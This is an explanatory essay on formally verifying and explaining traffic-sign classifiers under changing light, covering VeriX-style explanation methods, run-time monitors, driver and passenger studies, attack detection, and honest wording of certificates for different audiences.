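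A run-time monitor estimates the exposure error in each picture of a sign by comparing the measured brightness with the exposure control's target and counting the saturated pixels. If the estimated error is outside the certified range, the monitor rejects the label. The planner then treats the sign as unread and relies on the next picture, the map or a cautious speed. Monitors can also examine the network itself. Mitra and colleagues mention an earlier TaxiNet study that used such checks to filter out suspect inputs, and this filtering made the whole system safer.

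Suppose the car passes 10,000 signs, and the exposure is outside the range at 200 of them. If the monitor catches 95% of these cases, it misses 10. For the other 9,800 signs, the certificates lead us to expect a correct and stable label at about 9,310 and give no assurance for the remaining 490. The car may well read most of those 490 correctly, but the argument needs other evidence for them. In this example, a better network would reduce the number of signs without assurance far more than a better monitor would.

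The monitor can accept pictures that the certificate doesn't cover. For example, a lamp post's shadow across one digit barely changes the sign's average brightness, so the monitor would accept the picture. Shadows therefore need a separate claim with its own evidence. A monitor that rejects too many good pictures is also harmful, because too many signs then go unread.

The monitor's records are also useful after the drive. If the monitor rejects 6% of signs on the road when the developers expected 2%, either the exposure control is worse than they assumed or the monitor is too sensitive. The certificates are still mathematically correct, but the safety case needs revising because its assumption about exposure is no longer supported.

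## Explanations that carry a proof

A certificate can prove that a classifier labels a sign "80" at every brightness in a range, but it doesn't show whether the classifier relies on the digits or on the hedge behind the sign. To find out, engineers usually run an explanation method, a program that marks the parts of the picture that mattered for the label. Most of these methods come without a guarantee, and Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) argue in *VERIX* that this makes them unsuitable for high-risk uses. In their example, a network diagnoses skin conditions. If the explanation marks only the lesion, but patients with similar lesions and a different skin tone get a different diagnosis, the explanation is wrong and hides the network's bias. Similarly, a wrong explanation of a traffic sign's label could lead an assessor to conclude that the hedge has no effect.

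### Saliency maps and anchors

A saliency map is a heat map laid over the picture. In the simplest version, the program computes how fast the score of the predicted class changes as each pixel changes slightly, and highlights the pixels with the steepest slopes. This is quick, but a slope describes only very small changes. Suppose the margin depends on one pixel x as

m = 0.3 − 4·ReLU(x − 0.75)

and the pixel's value is 0.7. The slope there is zero, so the map leaves the pixel dark. If the pixel brightens to 0.85, the margin falls to −0.1 and the label changes. More elaborate versions avoid some of these errors. However, according to Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, they often show only correlations and can be unstable.

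Anchors, another well-known method, cuts the picture into segments and looks for a few that are enough to keep the label. It tests a candidate set by keeping those segments, replacing the rest of the picture many times, and counting how often the label stays the same. The set is an anchor if the label stays the same often enough.

Wu, Wu and Barrett applied Anchors to two pictures of a "keep right" sign from GTSRB. In one, strong light behind the sign disturbed the segmentation, and the anchor included an area outside the sign. In the other, they kept the anchor and replaced the background, and the network classified the result as "yield" with 99.92% confidence. They also laid 100 traffic-sign anchors over other pictures from the dataset. The network kept the label every time for 72 of the anchors when each was tested on 10 pictures, for 23 with 100 pictures, and for 15 with 1,000.

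These counts are consistent with the guarantee Anchors gives. An anchor that keeps the label in 95% of trials has a 60% chance of keeping it in all of ten trials and less than a 1% chance of keeping it in all of 100. The danger is that readers will mistake a statement about most backgrounds for one about all of them.

### How VeriX builds an explanation

VeriX, the system that Wu, Wu and Barrett built, replaces the random trials with a verifier. It looks for a set A of pixels such that the label stays the same for every picture x' with

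x'ᵢ = xᵢ for each pixel i in A, and |x'ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every other pixel.

They call such a set a robust explanation. It is optimal if removing any one pixel from A would break the guarantee.

The search goes through the pixels one at a time:

1. Put the pixels in some order. Start with no free pixels and an empty explanation.
2. Take the next pixel. Ask the verifier whether the label can change when this pixel and all the free pixels move by up to ε and everything else stays fixed.
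3. If the verifier proves that the label cannot change, add the pixel to the free ones.
4. If it finds a picture with another label, add the pixel to the explanation and save that picture.
5. Continue until every pixel is either free or in the explanation.

The saved pictures are counterfactuals, concrete examples of how the label could have been different. The search already produces one for each pixel in the explanation, so they require no extra computation.

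VeriX uses Marabou, the verifier from the Airbus study. If the verifier is sound, so is the explanation. If the verifier runs out of time on a pixel, VeriX adds that pixel to the explanation, which keeps the guarantee but may make the explanation larger than necessary. When the researchers switched to a verifier that is sound but incomplete, the average traffic-sign explanation grew from 357 to 385 pixels.

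An empty explanation is a good result because it means the label stays the same even when every pixel changes by up to ε. VeriX explains wrong labels in the same way as right ones. If the network read a dirty "80" as "60", VeriX would return a set of pixels sufficient for "60".

On traffic signs, the explanations mostly lay inside the sign, for example on the arrow of "keep right" or the number 50. For "road work" and "no passing", they included the white area around the dark symbols. On average, an explanation covered 357 of the picture's 1,024 pixels and took 854 seconds to compute.

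The bound ε was 0.5% of the pixel range, slightly more than one brightness step of an 8-bit camera. The paper reports 100% robustness for VeriX, but only against changes of that size, whereas it tested the anchors against entirely different backgrounds. A VeriX explanation might not hold against a new background either.

### Two minimal explanations for one label

The order in which the search tests the pixels can change the explanation. Take a two-class classifier with a margin of 0.32 and three input features with weights of 2, 1 and 0.5, so that moving feature 1 by 0.1 changes the margin by 0.2. If each free feature may move by up to 0.15, the lowest margin is 0.32 minus 0.15 times the sum of the free features' weights.

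| Step | Least sensitive first | Lowest margin | Most sensitive first | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Free 3 | 0.245 | Free 1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | Free 3 and 2 | 0.095 | Free 1 and 2 | −0.13 |
| 3 | Free 3, 2 and 1 | −0.205 | Free 1 and 3 | −0.055 |
| Explanation | Feature 1 | | Features 2 and 3 | |

In the first order, only the last test fails, so the explanation is feature 1. In the second, feature 1 passes and uses up almost the whole margin, so features 2 and 3 both fail and form the explanation. Both explanations are correct and minimal, because neither stays valid if any feature is removed, but only the first is the smallest possible. For a whole picture, finding the smallest explanation can mean searching through exponentially many minimal ones, so none of the systems described here does this.

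Wu, Wu and Barrett call the free features "irrelevant", which is misleading because the "irrelevant" feature in the second explanation has the largest weight. A formal explanation identifies one set of features sufficient for the label, but other features may matter just as much.

VeriX tests the least sensitive pixels first. For traffic signs, it measures each pixel's sensitivity by setting the pixel to zero and recording how far the score of the predicted class falls. Testing pixels in this order gave only slightly smaller explanations than a random order, which gave explanations of 384 pixels on average.

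A verifier can also help rank features. EVA, published by Thomas Fel and colleagues in 2022, scores a region by how much the verified worst case improves when that region is held fixed. In the three-feature example, the lowest margin is −0.205 when all the features can vary. Holding feature 1 fixed raises it by 0.30, feature 2 by 0.15 and feature 3 by 0.075. Unlike a slope, this ranking accounts for the whole range of movement, but it doesn't show which features are enough to keep the label.

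### VeriX+ and FaVeX

VeriX calls the verifier once per pixel, up to 1,024 times for one traffic sign. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), published at the AI conference AAAI, presents VeriX+, which produces smaller explanations in less time.

VeriX+ chooses a better order with bound propagation. For each pixel, it computes how low the score of the predicted class could fall if only that pixel moved by up to ε, and it first tests the pixels that could lower the score least. It also tests pixels in batches. If the verifier proves that a whole batch can be free, VeriX+ doesn't test its members separately. Otherwise, it halves the batch and tries again. Batching doesn't change the explanation, because the order stays the same. Within each test, VeriX+ checks the highest-scoring rival class first, so tests that fail usually fail early.

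On a convolutional traffic-sign network, these changes reduced the average explanation from 569 to 356 pixels and the time from 1,898 to 251 seconds. For one picture of a "30 mph" sign, the explanation shrank from 276 to 117 pixels, almost all of them in the central area with the number. The averages exclude pictures with empty explanations.

FaVeX (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, ECOOP 2026) speeds up the search further by reusing work between queries to the verifier, since each query differs only slightly from the previous one. When the verifier has split a problem into cases, FaVeX can reuse those cases for the next pixel. Its search for a counterfactual starts from the most promising picture of the last search and varies only the new pixel. FaVeX also stops testing pixels in batches once a single pixel has failed, because large batches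 rarely succeed after that point.

On a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLU neurons, using the same verifier, testing pixels one by one took 688 seconds per picture, testing them in batches in the style of VeriX+ took 477, and FaVeX took 30. Compared with batches alone, reusing cases saved about 200 seconds and the faster search for counterfactuals saved about 220. The order of the pixels also mattered far more here than in the original VeriX experiment. Explanations averaged 852 pixels with VeriX's order and 287 with FaVeX's.

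| System | Traffic-sign network | ε | Pixels in explanation | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | Convolutional | 0.005 | 357 | 854 |
| VeriX, rerun for the VeriX+ paper | Convolutional | 0.01 | 569 | 1,898 |
| VeriX+ | Convolutional | 0.01 | 356 | 251 |
| FaVeX | Fully connected, 20 ReLUs | 0.05 | 352 | 26 |
| FaVeX | Fully connected, 100 ReLUs | 0.1 | 287 | 30 |

The FaVeX rows allow each pixel to change much more, but their networks are tiny. The networks also distinguish only ten kinds of sign, a simplification that De Palma and colleagues adopted from VeriX.

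For larger networks, the verifier often runs out of time, and the explanation fills up with unresolved pixels. De Palma and colleagues therefore divide the pixels into three groups. Invariants are pixels that the verifier has proved can all vary together without changing the label. Counterfactual pixels come with a picture that the network labels differently, and unknown pixels are those the verifier couldn't resolve. While testing the remaining pixels, their method, FaVeX, also lets the unknown ones vary, which makes counterfactuals easier to find. Holding the counterfactual and unknown pixels fixed still guarantees the label.

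They tested this on a network with about 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million parameters, trained to be easy to verify. On average, over only three small colour photographs, the usual kind of explanation took about seven hours per picture and found no counterfactuals. The three-way version took 109 minutes and found counterfactuals for 467 pixels, with 266 unknown. They did not test this network on traffic signs.

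### Could this stop sign be read as 60 km/h?

VeriX treats every wrong label alike, but mistaking a stop sign for "60 km/h" is far more dangerous than mistaking it for "no passing". Wang and colleagues designed ViTaX to examine one dangerous alternative at a time. The user names the class to rule out, here "60 km/h". ViTaX computes how strongly each input value affects the score for "60 km/h" and ranks the values from most to least sensitive. It then looks for the longest list, starting from the top of this ranking, whose values can all change by up to ε without the score for "60 km/h" reaching the score for "stop". A binary search finds where the list ends, which takes about twelve calls to the verifier for the 3,072 colour values of a 32 × 32 picture.

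The resulting "even if" statement is that the network will not rank "60" above "stop" even if these sensitive features all change by up to ε. For a "straight ahead" sign with "turn right" or "turn left" as the alternative, ViTaX marked the side of the arrow's shaft where the head of the other arrow would appear.

A ViTaX set therefore has the opposite meaning to a VeriX set. In the three-feature example, the ViTaX search frees feature 1, finds a lowest margin of 0.02, and fails when it also frees feature 2. It returns feature 1, as VeriX does when it tests the least sensitive feature first. The VeriX result means that the label cannot change if feature 1 stays fixed and the others move, whereas the ViTaX result means that the label cannot change if feature 1 moves and the others stay fixed.

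In the published comparison on a convolutional traffic-sign network, the average ViTaX set had 31 features and took 47 seconds, while the average VeriX set had 765 and took 1,536 seconds. Wang and colleagues count the smaller set as the better explanation, but the features in a ViTaX set are the ones that may change, so a larger set is a stronger guarantee. A small set can mean that the network is fragile. It can also mean that the verifier proved less. In a test on handwritten digits, an approximate verifier returned sets of 111 features and an exact one returned sets of 130, so the approximate verifier scored better on size because it proved less.

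The speed advantage is more convincing, although it is partly due to ViTaX solving an easier problem. ViTaX only has to rule out one class, and only for changes to the features in its set. Suppose that class is "60", and the scores are 5 for "stop", 4.5 for "no passing" and 2 for "60". If a change in the picture shifts the scores to 4, 4.2 and 3, "stop" still beats "60" and the ViTaX guarantee holds, but the network now returns "no passing". Full local robustness requires "stop" to beat all 42 other classes in GTSRB when any pixel can change. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee may not extend to other classes.

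A ViTaX set may reveal little about the rest of the picture. One test in the ViTaX paper held the set fixed and replaced the features outside it with features from pictures of the dangerous class. On traffic signs, the label changed to the dangerous class in about 30% of trials, compared with 7% for the much larger VeriX sets. For a given stop sign, the proof therefore rules out a reading of 60 km/h only when the changes are confined to the set's features and are no larger than ε.

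They also ran ViTaX on larger networks for handwritten digits, with up to about 694,000 parameters, in under 70 seconds per picture. They used a verifier option called CP-Star for these networks, which they attribute to a paper on probabilistic robustness analysis, so these results are probably statistical guarantees rather than proofs.

Singling out dangerous classes would work well for certificates that cover changes of light. A verifier could prove that the classifier scores "stop" above every speed limit for all gains from 0.8 to 1.2 and all shifts from −0.1 to 0.1. This is easier than proving that the label never changes, and it covers the errors that matter most. An engineer might accept a classifier that sometimes reads a dark stop sign as "no passing" or as unreadable, but not one that reads it as "60".

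### Pixels that move separately and light that moves them together

The guarantees of VeriX, VeriX+, FaVeX and ViTaX all allow the free pixels to change independently of each other, whereas a change in brightness moves all the pixels together. Wu, Wu and Barrett apply VeriX to TaxiNet, the aircraft taxiing network, with ε = 5%. Their proof doesn't support their suggestion that the position estimate would stay acceptable under modest changes, such as differences in brightness caused by the weather. It holds the pixels in the explanation fixed, many of them on the centreline, and brighter weather would change those pixels too. Leaving clipping aside, a uniform shift changes every pixel, so if the explanation contains even one pixel, the proved set contains no uniformly brightened picture.

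The three-feature example shows how far the two kinds of change can differ. So far only the sizes of the weights mattered. Suppose they are 2, −1 and −0.5. VeriX still returns the same explanations, because independent features can each move in the harmful direction. But if a change in brightness shifts all three features by the same b, the margin becomes

0.32 + (2 − 1 − 0.5)·b = 0.32 + 0.5·b.

For b between −0.15 and 0.15, the margin never falls below 0.245, so the label is stable under this change of light without holding any feature fixed. With weights of 2, 1 and 0.5, a shift of −0.15 would lower the margin to −0.205 and change the label. The VeriX explanation is the same in both cases, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the label is stable under a change in brightness.

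One way to adapt VeriX would be to hold some pixels fixed and shift the others by a common b. But this describes an odd scene, in which the digits keep their brightness while everything around them gets lighter. The search can also return the wrong explanation. With weights of 2, −1 and −0.5 and shifts of up to 0.2, freeing feature 1 alone gives a lowest margin of −0.08, so the search puts feature 1 in the explanation. But freeing all three features gives a lowest margin of 0.22, so the correct explanation is empty. This can't happen when pixels vary independently, because freeing another pixel only adds pictures to the set, whereas under a common shift it replaces the old pictures with different ones.

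### What an explanation under changing light would state

A more useful definition would let the light change the whole picture and then allow some pixels to change further. For a speed limit sign, the claim might be:

*For every gain from 0.8 to 1.2 and every shift from −0.1 to 0.1, the network returns "80" as long as the pixels of the digits follow the light formula exactly, and every other pixel is within ε of the value that the formula gives.*

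This kind of explanation would have to include the original picture, the light formula with its clipping step, the ranges of gain and shift, the pixels in the explanation, and ε. It would also need to specify whether the proof rules out every other class or only some.

If the explanation includes every pixel, its claim is an ordinary photometric certificate. An explanation of this kind therefore exists only if the picture already has a certificate for the same range of light. VeriX doesn't require one, because it holds the pixels in the explanation fixed, so an explanation that includes every pixel allows no change to the picture.

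The step-by-step search works again, because freeing another pixel can only enlarge the set of allowed pictures. Suppose the weights are 2, −1 and −0.5, the common shift is at most 0.15, and each free feature can move by a further 0.1. The change in light alone lowers the margin to 0.245. Freeing feature 3 lowers it to 0.195, and freeing feature 2 as well lowers it to 0.095. Freeing feature 1 too would lower it below zero, to −0.105, so feature 1 must stay fixed and is the explanation. This time the guarantee also holds as the brightness changes within the allowed range.

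The light layers that apply gain and shift before the classifier need only one extra input for each free pixel, but each of these inputs adds an unknown, which would make the proofs harder. They may still be easier than the Airbus proofs for noise and brightness together, in which every pixel was free.

Explanations would take much less computation if they treated the light settings themselves as the features. The two-pixel classifier from the first section has the margin 0.1·a − b + 0.2, as long as no pixel clips. In this example, the gain a ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and the shift b from −0.35 to 0.35. With b held at 0, the margin never falls below 0.28, so the gain can vary without changing the label. If the shift varies too, the label can change. At a = 1 and b = 0.35, for example, the first pixel clips and the margin is −0.1. Two calls to a verifier, instead of a thousand, are therefore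 enough to identify the shift as the explanation, and an engineer would know to look at exposure offsets before contrast.

None of the papers on VeriX, VeriX+, FaVeX and ViTaX builds either kind of explanation. Their definitions all limit how far individual input values may move. Tools that handle changes of light and tools that produce explanations both exist, and combining them looks more like engineering than a new mathematical problem, at least for small networks.

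### Computing time

At 251 seconds per picture, VeriX+ would take about 37 days to explain all 12,630 GTSRB test images on one workstation. That is too slow for use while driving, but explanations are mostly useful afterwards, when an engineer wants to know why a network misread a particular sign and can wait several minutes or even an hour. Explaining a random sample of 400 test images would take a little over a day.

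The size of the network is a more serious limit. Wu, Li and colleagues say that their method does not yet scale to large modern networks, which they attribute to the difficulty of the underlying problem. De Palma and colleagues put the practical limit for optimal explanations at 20 to 60 ReLUs. Their own method gives useful results on far larger networks, but leaves many pixels undecided.

### Large explanations

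The average traffic-sign explanation from VeriX+ covers 35% of the picture. A person may learn little from seeing a third of the pixels highlighted, and De Palma and colleagues themselves describe explanations that cover much of a picture as too coarse to be meaningful. Wu, Li and colleagues measure an explanation's quality by its size but admit there is no consensus that this is the right measure.

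The size of an explanation depends on ε. A larger ε usually makes explanations larger, and a small enough ε makes them empty, so an explanation may have few pixels only because somebody chose a small bound. Size also depends on the order of the pixels and the verifier's time limit. Comparing explanation sizes between two networks is fair only if ε, the pixel order and the time limit are the same for both.

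Explanation size can still be informative if used carefully. On a small network for handwritten digits, Wu, Li and colleagues found that explanations averaged 177 pixels when the label was right and 399 when it was wrong. On another digit network, explanation size separated real digits from other pictures, including traffic signs, better than the network's confidence did. They also report that size helps to detect misclassified pictures. A sign label with an unusually large explanation might therefore be worth checking, although computing the explanation takes too long for use on the road.

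### Reasons that a person would recognise

If someone asks why the car slowed down, "because the sign showed 30" is a reason. A list of 117 pixels that suffice for "30" within a bound of 1% only gives them a fact about the network, with no reference to a shape, a digit or a rule of the road.

Some formal explanations also look strange. For a handwritten "2", VeriX included dark background pixels, because white strokes there could have turned the digit into a "0" or a "3". On the taxiway, it marked an empty stretch of ground, because the network's output depends on there being no centreline there. Both make sense once a person explains them, but that second explanation carries no proof. Wang and colleagues say that studies with experts are still needed to find out whether their explanations help in practice.

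Formal explanations are probably more useful for checking a reason than for finding one. An engineer who believes that the network reads the sign and ignores its surroundings can mark the face of the sign by hand as the set A, then use the verifier to try to prove that no change of up to ε elsewhere alters the label. If the proof succeeds, the engineer has a true statement that a person can understand. If it fails with a counterexample, the engineer has a picture in which changing only the hedge makes the network label an "80" as another sign. This takes one call to the verifier instead of up to a thousand, and there is no need to choose which minimal explanation to show. The method also works with the light formula, so the same proof could cover the sign in shade and in sun.

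## What drivers, passengers and assessors can be told

An engineer may be able to prove that the face of a sign is enough for the label "80", in shade and in sun. Researchers disagree about whether people in the car benefit from being told about such proofs. *From Black Box to Transparency*, an article on trust in automated driving, describes two camps. One holds that people can trust a system based on safety assurances and social consensus, without understanding how it works. The other considers transparency essential, especially when safety is at stake. A certificate is a safety assurance and a formal explanation offers some transparency, so showing them together might seem to satisfy both camps.

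More trust is not always better. In *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, a survey, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) describe the aim as calibration, meaning that a person's trust should match what the system can do. People may leave a system unused if they trust it too little, or use it for things it cannot do if they trust it too much. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, review both certification and explanation as ways to make neural networks trustworthy, and warn that people tend to overtrust automation. A photometric certificate covers so little of what a car does that it should barely change anybody's trust in the car, but describing the result as "mathematically proven" could easily change that trust a lot.

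### Who has to decide what

The survey by Omeiza and colleagues sorts the audiences for explanations into three groups: end users; developers and technicians; and regulators, auditors, accident investigators and insurers. For certificates, it helps to consider what each person must decide. A driver who may have to take over decides within seconds whether to look up and grab the wheel. A passenger without controls can decide only whether to get in and, in some cars, whether to ask for a stop. An engineer decides what to fix next, and an assessor decides whether the evidence supports a safety claim.

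Only the engineer and the assessor have time to read the definition of a perturbation set. The driver needs to know whether the car has correctly recognized the sign ahead, which a certificate for a test image doesn't show.

### Drivers who may have to take over

In one well-known simulator experiment, which *Information vs situation* summarises, the car braked automatically and gave drivers a message beforehand. They drove poorly when the message only described the action, such as "The car is braking", and better when it gave the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", which they also preferred. Giving both led to the safest driving but also to more negative feelings. A manufacturer that tests only which message drivers like could therefore choose a less safe one. *Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, a systematic review of 59 articles, also finds that reasons work better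 than descriptions of actions, but notes that there is little research on how types of explanation affect drivers.

Newer results are mixed. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) describes a simulator study with 64 participants at Level 3, where the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver must take over on request. An explanatory display did not significantly reduce takeover time compared with a basic one. If half the participants saw each display, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed a smaller benefit. *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) reports that showing drivers what the car perceives made them switch the automation off less often, without slowing their response when they had to take over. Switching it off less often is an improvement only if the drivers had been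 doing so needlessly. The wording of explanations also matters. In *Explaining Authoritative Control Interventions in Automated Driving* (2025), 46 participants saw three variations of a text message after the car had overridden them, and the messages affected how they behaved and how they judged the intervention.

The case for caution concerns drivers' attention. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), another simulator study, found that drivers who trusted the automation more paid less attention to monitoring it. *Trust, risk perception, and intention to use autonomous vehicles*, a review, cites an earlier experiment by Körber and colleagues as evidence that promoting trust can lead to overtrust and worse takeovers.

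A misread traffic sign is often what *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls a silent failure. The car carries on with a wrong picture of the road and doesn't ask the driver to take over, so the driver has to notice the error unaided. For example, a car might misread 10 signs in 1,000, and its driver might catch eight of these errors. If a "verified" badge made the driver less watchful, so that they caught only six, uncaught errors would double from two to four. The certificate wouldn't offset this, because proving something about the network doesn't reduce the number of signs it misreads.

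Warnings can also do harm. According to *Trust in Automated Vehicles*, an editorial introducing a set of studies, screen failures caused by a cyberattack led people to take control and then drive worse. Another study in the set found that drivers complied with takeover requests and responded faster when the car was highly reliable. A false warning can therefore cause a needless takeover and perhaps slow the driver's response to later requests. In *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues explained attacks on the car's perception to drivers in a Level 3 simulator. Their preliminary results suggest that the benefit depends on the type of attack.

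### Passengers who cannot take over

In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) ask whether passengers want to hear about perception errors that don't affect the driving. They put 39 people in a virtual-reality simulator for three drives of about four minutes each. The car always drove correctly and announced what it saw. On one drive the announcements were vague, calling every car, van or bicycle a "vehicle", which hid errors. On the other two they were specific, and one of 22 was wrong on one drive and 12 of 24 on the other. During each drive, participants could press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe, and afterwards they rated their feelings on a seven-point scale.

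| Announcements | Wrong announcements | Felt safety | Anxiety | Wish to take over | Button presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Hidden | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.3 |
| Specific | 1 of 22 | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 1.6 |
| Specific | 12 of 24 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.9 |

Anxiety rose by 1.14 points, or about 0.8 standard deviations, between the two specific drives. The wish to take over differed significantly only between the vague drive and the one with 12 errors. According to the paper's abstract, vague explanations also made people feel less safe, but the averages are almost the same (4.89 and 4.93) and do not differ significantly. Each condition had its own route through the simulated town, so the routes may account for some of the differences.

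The vague announcements kept passengers about as calm as specific ones that were nearly always right. When a car is driving well and its passengers can't intervene, keeping them calm this way may be kind. But vague announcements would sound the same however many errors the perception system made, so passengers can't use them to tell good perception from bad. The
statement "Our perception system is formally verified" has the same limitation.

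### When the explanation is wrong

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of wrong explanations in an online experiment with 232 people, mostly young adults. Each participant watched videos of nine simulated driving scenes, each 10 to 30 seconds long, in three versions. The car drove identically in all three, and only the explanation of its driving changed. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the correct explanation gave that reason, the second gave a cyclist as the reason, and the third gave a cyclist and also wrongly described the car as merging right.

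| Outcome | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

The standard errors imply that comfort ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so comfort fell by roughly 0.4 standard deviations when the explanation gave a wrong reason and 0.75 when it also described the wrong action. Confidence in the car's driving also fell, although the driving was the same. Confidence fell by a further 0.45 points when acting on the false description would have caused an accident.

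The participants rated videos and could not take control of the car. Seeing the same scene three times probably made the errors easier to notice. Because every video came with an explanation, the study can't show whether a correct explanation is better than none.

One side result was that people were less willing to rely on the car in scenes they rated as more harmful. After accounting for harm, they were more willing to rely on it in scenes they rated as difficult to drive. If this holds for bad light, passengers may rely on the car more when its camera performs worst.

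The participants could catch the errors because they could see the road. Kaufman and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss wrong explanations and believe the system anyway. Wrong statements about a certificate are hard to catch in the same way. A passenger can see that a person the system calls a cyclist is a pedestrian, but can't check a claim about brightness factors by looking out of the window. Overstating a certificate would therefore probably not reduce trust in the manufacturer until something went wrong, which makes it tempting.

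### Explanations as an attack alarm

Engineers could also use explanations without showing them to anyone. If somebody tampers with a picture so that the network misreads a sign, the heat map of important pixels might look odd, and the car could raise an alarm. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on the German traffic sign images in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explainable AI for Adversarial Attack Detection*.

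The classifier was 90% accurate. The attacks changed every pixel slightly in the direction that most increased the network's error, and at moderate strengths they succeeded more than 80% of the time. The detector, NoiseCAM, computes two kinds of heat map and subtracts one from the other. The difference should be close to zero for an ordinary picture and large for an attacked one. NoiseCAM flags a picture as attacked if its score exceeds a threshold.

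The abstract says that the method identified attacks in about 53% of cases, but that figure is the share of all pictures, attacked or not, that the detector sorted correctly. A coin toss would get 50%. The detector caught 45% of the weakest attacks and only 32% of the strongest. It scored a randomly chosen attacked picture higher than a randomly chosen untouched one 52% to 53% of the time, where 50% would mean that the score carries no information. In a separate evaluation with another threshold, the detector did worse than a coin toss.

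For the strongest attacks, the published figures imply that the alarm also went off for about 26% of untouched pictures. If one road sign in 10,000 had been tampered with, a car would raise about 2,600 false alarms for every 10,000 signs and catch the real attack one time in three, so drivers would stop paying attention to the alarm.

A much simpler detector, which uses only the network's confidence, caught more than 90% of the attacks. It ranked an attacked picture above an untouched one 78% to 83% of the time. According to the paper, its overall accuracy was lower than that of the heat-map methods, but the reported 57% to 67% is higher. The detector still isn't usable as a warning, because these figures imply false alarms on more than half of the untouched pictures.

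Pan and colleagues published the study in the journal *Mathematics* in March 2026, after a preprint in January. They conclude that heat maps are better suited to analysing failures and auditing a system than to detecting attacks on the road. The result covers one small network, one kind of heat map and deliberate attacks, so it doesn't rule out an alarm based on formal explanations. The size of such explanations helped to flag misread pictures in the VeriX+ experiments, but the explanations take minutes to compute. The study also shows that an attack can change the label while the heat map stays on the sign, so a sensible-looking explanation is no evidence that the label is right.

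### Joining a certificate to an explanation

No published system appears to turn a formal certificate into a message for drivers or passengers and test the message on them. The closest is SEVIN, Parameshwaran and Wang's method for proving steering properties over regions of an autoencoder's codes. They call verification interpretable if it gives people an understandable link between the property, the inputs and the outputs. One of their examples is that the network steers left for every picture in the left-turn set. An engineer can read that sentence far more easily than a list of pixels, but the method has no step for writing a message to a driver.

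A test with drivers wouldn't be hard to design. Half the participants would read that the sign reader is verified for changes in brightness, and half would not. The simulated car would then misread some signs, and the study would compare how many of these errors each group catches. With one misread sign per driver, it would need about 80 people in each group to reliably detect a drop from 80% to 60% in the share of errors caught.

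The simplest way to combine formal certificates with explanations for people is a summary for assessors, written during development. For example, the network might misread 15 of 1,000 independently chosen signs. For the other 985, the verifier finds 940 proofs and 35 counterexamples, and runs out of time on 10. Certified accuracy is 940 out of 1,000, or 94%. Leaving out the misread signs and the timeouts raises the figure to 940 out of 975, or 96.4%, but the assessor asked about all the signs. An honest summary gives all four counts, the formula for the light and the reason for choosing its range. A few counterexample pictures would also help.

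Accident investigators could use the same tools on a recorded picture. If the car read an "80" as "60" and the verifier proves that the reading stays "60" for all brightness factors from 0.8 to 1.2, no brightness correction within that range would have produced the right reading. The investigator can set aside a brightness error within that range as the cause and look for dirt, blur or a gap in the training data.

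A second way is to show a message during the drive when the exposure monitor described earlier is triggered. In the earlier example, the monitor caught 190 signs outside the certified range in every 10,000. If the network still reads 90% of those correctly, 171 of the 190 warnings would be about signs it had read correctly. An alarm for each would wear the driver out. The car could instead leave the speed limit blank on the display, which is accurate and requires no urgent action from the driver. An audible warning makes more sense when poor visibility affects the whole camera, and it has to come early enough to be useful, unlike some of the alerts in the Tesla investigation.

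The third way is to have a language model put the result into words. In the simulator study by Omeiza and colleagues, a simpler program did this. It predicted the car's action with a decision tree, picked out the conditions that mattered most and inserted them into a sentence template. When the prediction was wrong, the program instead used the simulator's own record of the scene, which no real car has.

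A language model would write more fluently and could answer follow-up questions, but it might drop the conditions that make a certificate true. Software can easily check that the rewritten text keeps the numbers 0.8 and 1.2. A sentence like "the car reads signs reliably in dim light" is much harder to catch, since it contains no wrong number but goes far beyond the proof. For drivers and passengers, it seems safer to let the model choose among sentences that a person has approved. Engineers and assessors can work with freer wording if the original record is attached.

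### One certificate in four versions

One example of a certificate is "label stable for brightness factors 0.8 to 1.2 on this image". The image is a labelled test photograph of an "80" sign, which the network classifies correctly. The factor multiplies every pixel value, and the proof accounts for clipping.

| Reader | True message | Tempting false message |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | "In one test picture, an 80 sign still read as 80 when we made the picture up to 20% darker or brighter. The car can misread other signs, so check the limit yourself." | "Sign reading verified in changing light." |
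| Passenger | "Engineers proved that modest changes in brightness do not alter how the software reads one test picture of a speed sign. This is not a safety rating for your ride." | "This car is mathematically proven to see at dusk." |
| Engineer | "This image, this network version: label 80 for every factor from 0.8 to 1.2, with clipping and no added shift. Nothing proved for other images or other changes." | "The network handles 20% brightness changes, so we can stop collecting dark images." |
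| Assessor | "For one correctly read test image, the label is the same at every brightness factor from 0.8 to 1.2. The proof gives no failure rate." | "The sign reader has no failures within 20% brightness." |

A good way to test a message is to look for a case where the certificate holds but the message is false. The dirty "80" from the first section, which the car reads as "60", is such a case for the driver. The proof about the test photograph is still correct, but the driver sees a wrong limit next to the word "verified". The false message implies that an answer is right because it doesn't change, and that a proof about one stored picture covers every sign on the road. Even in the true message, the driver can act only on the last sentence, the reminder to check. The dashboard needs only that reminder, and the full message belongs in the handbook, if anywhere.

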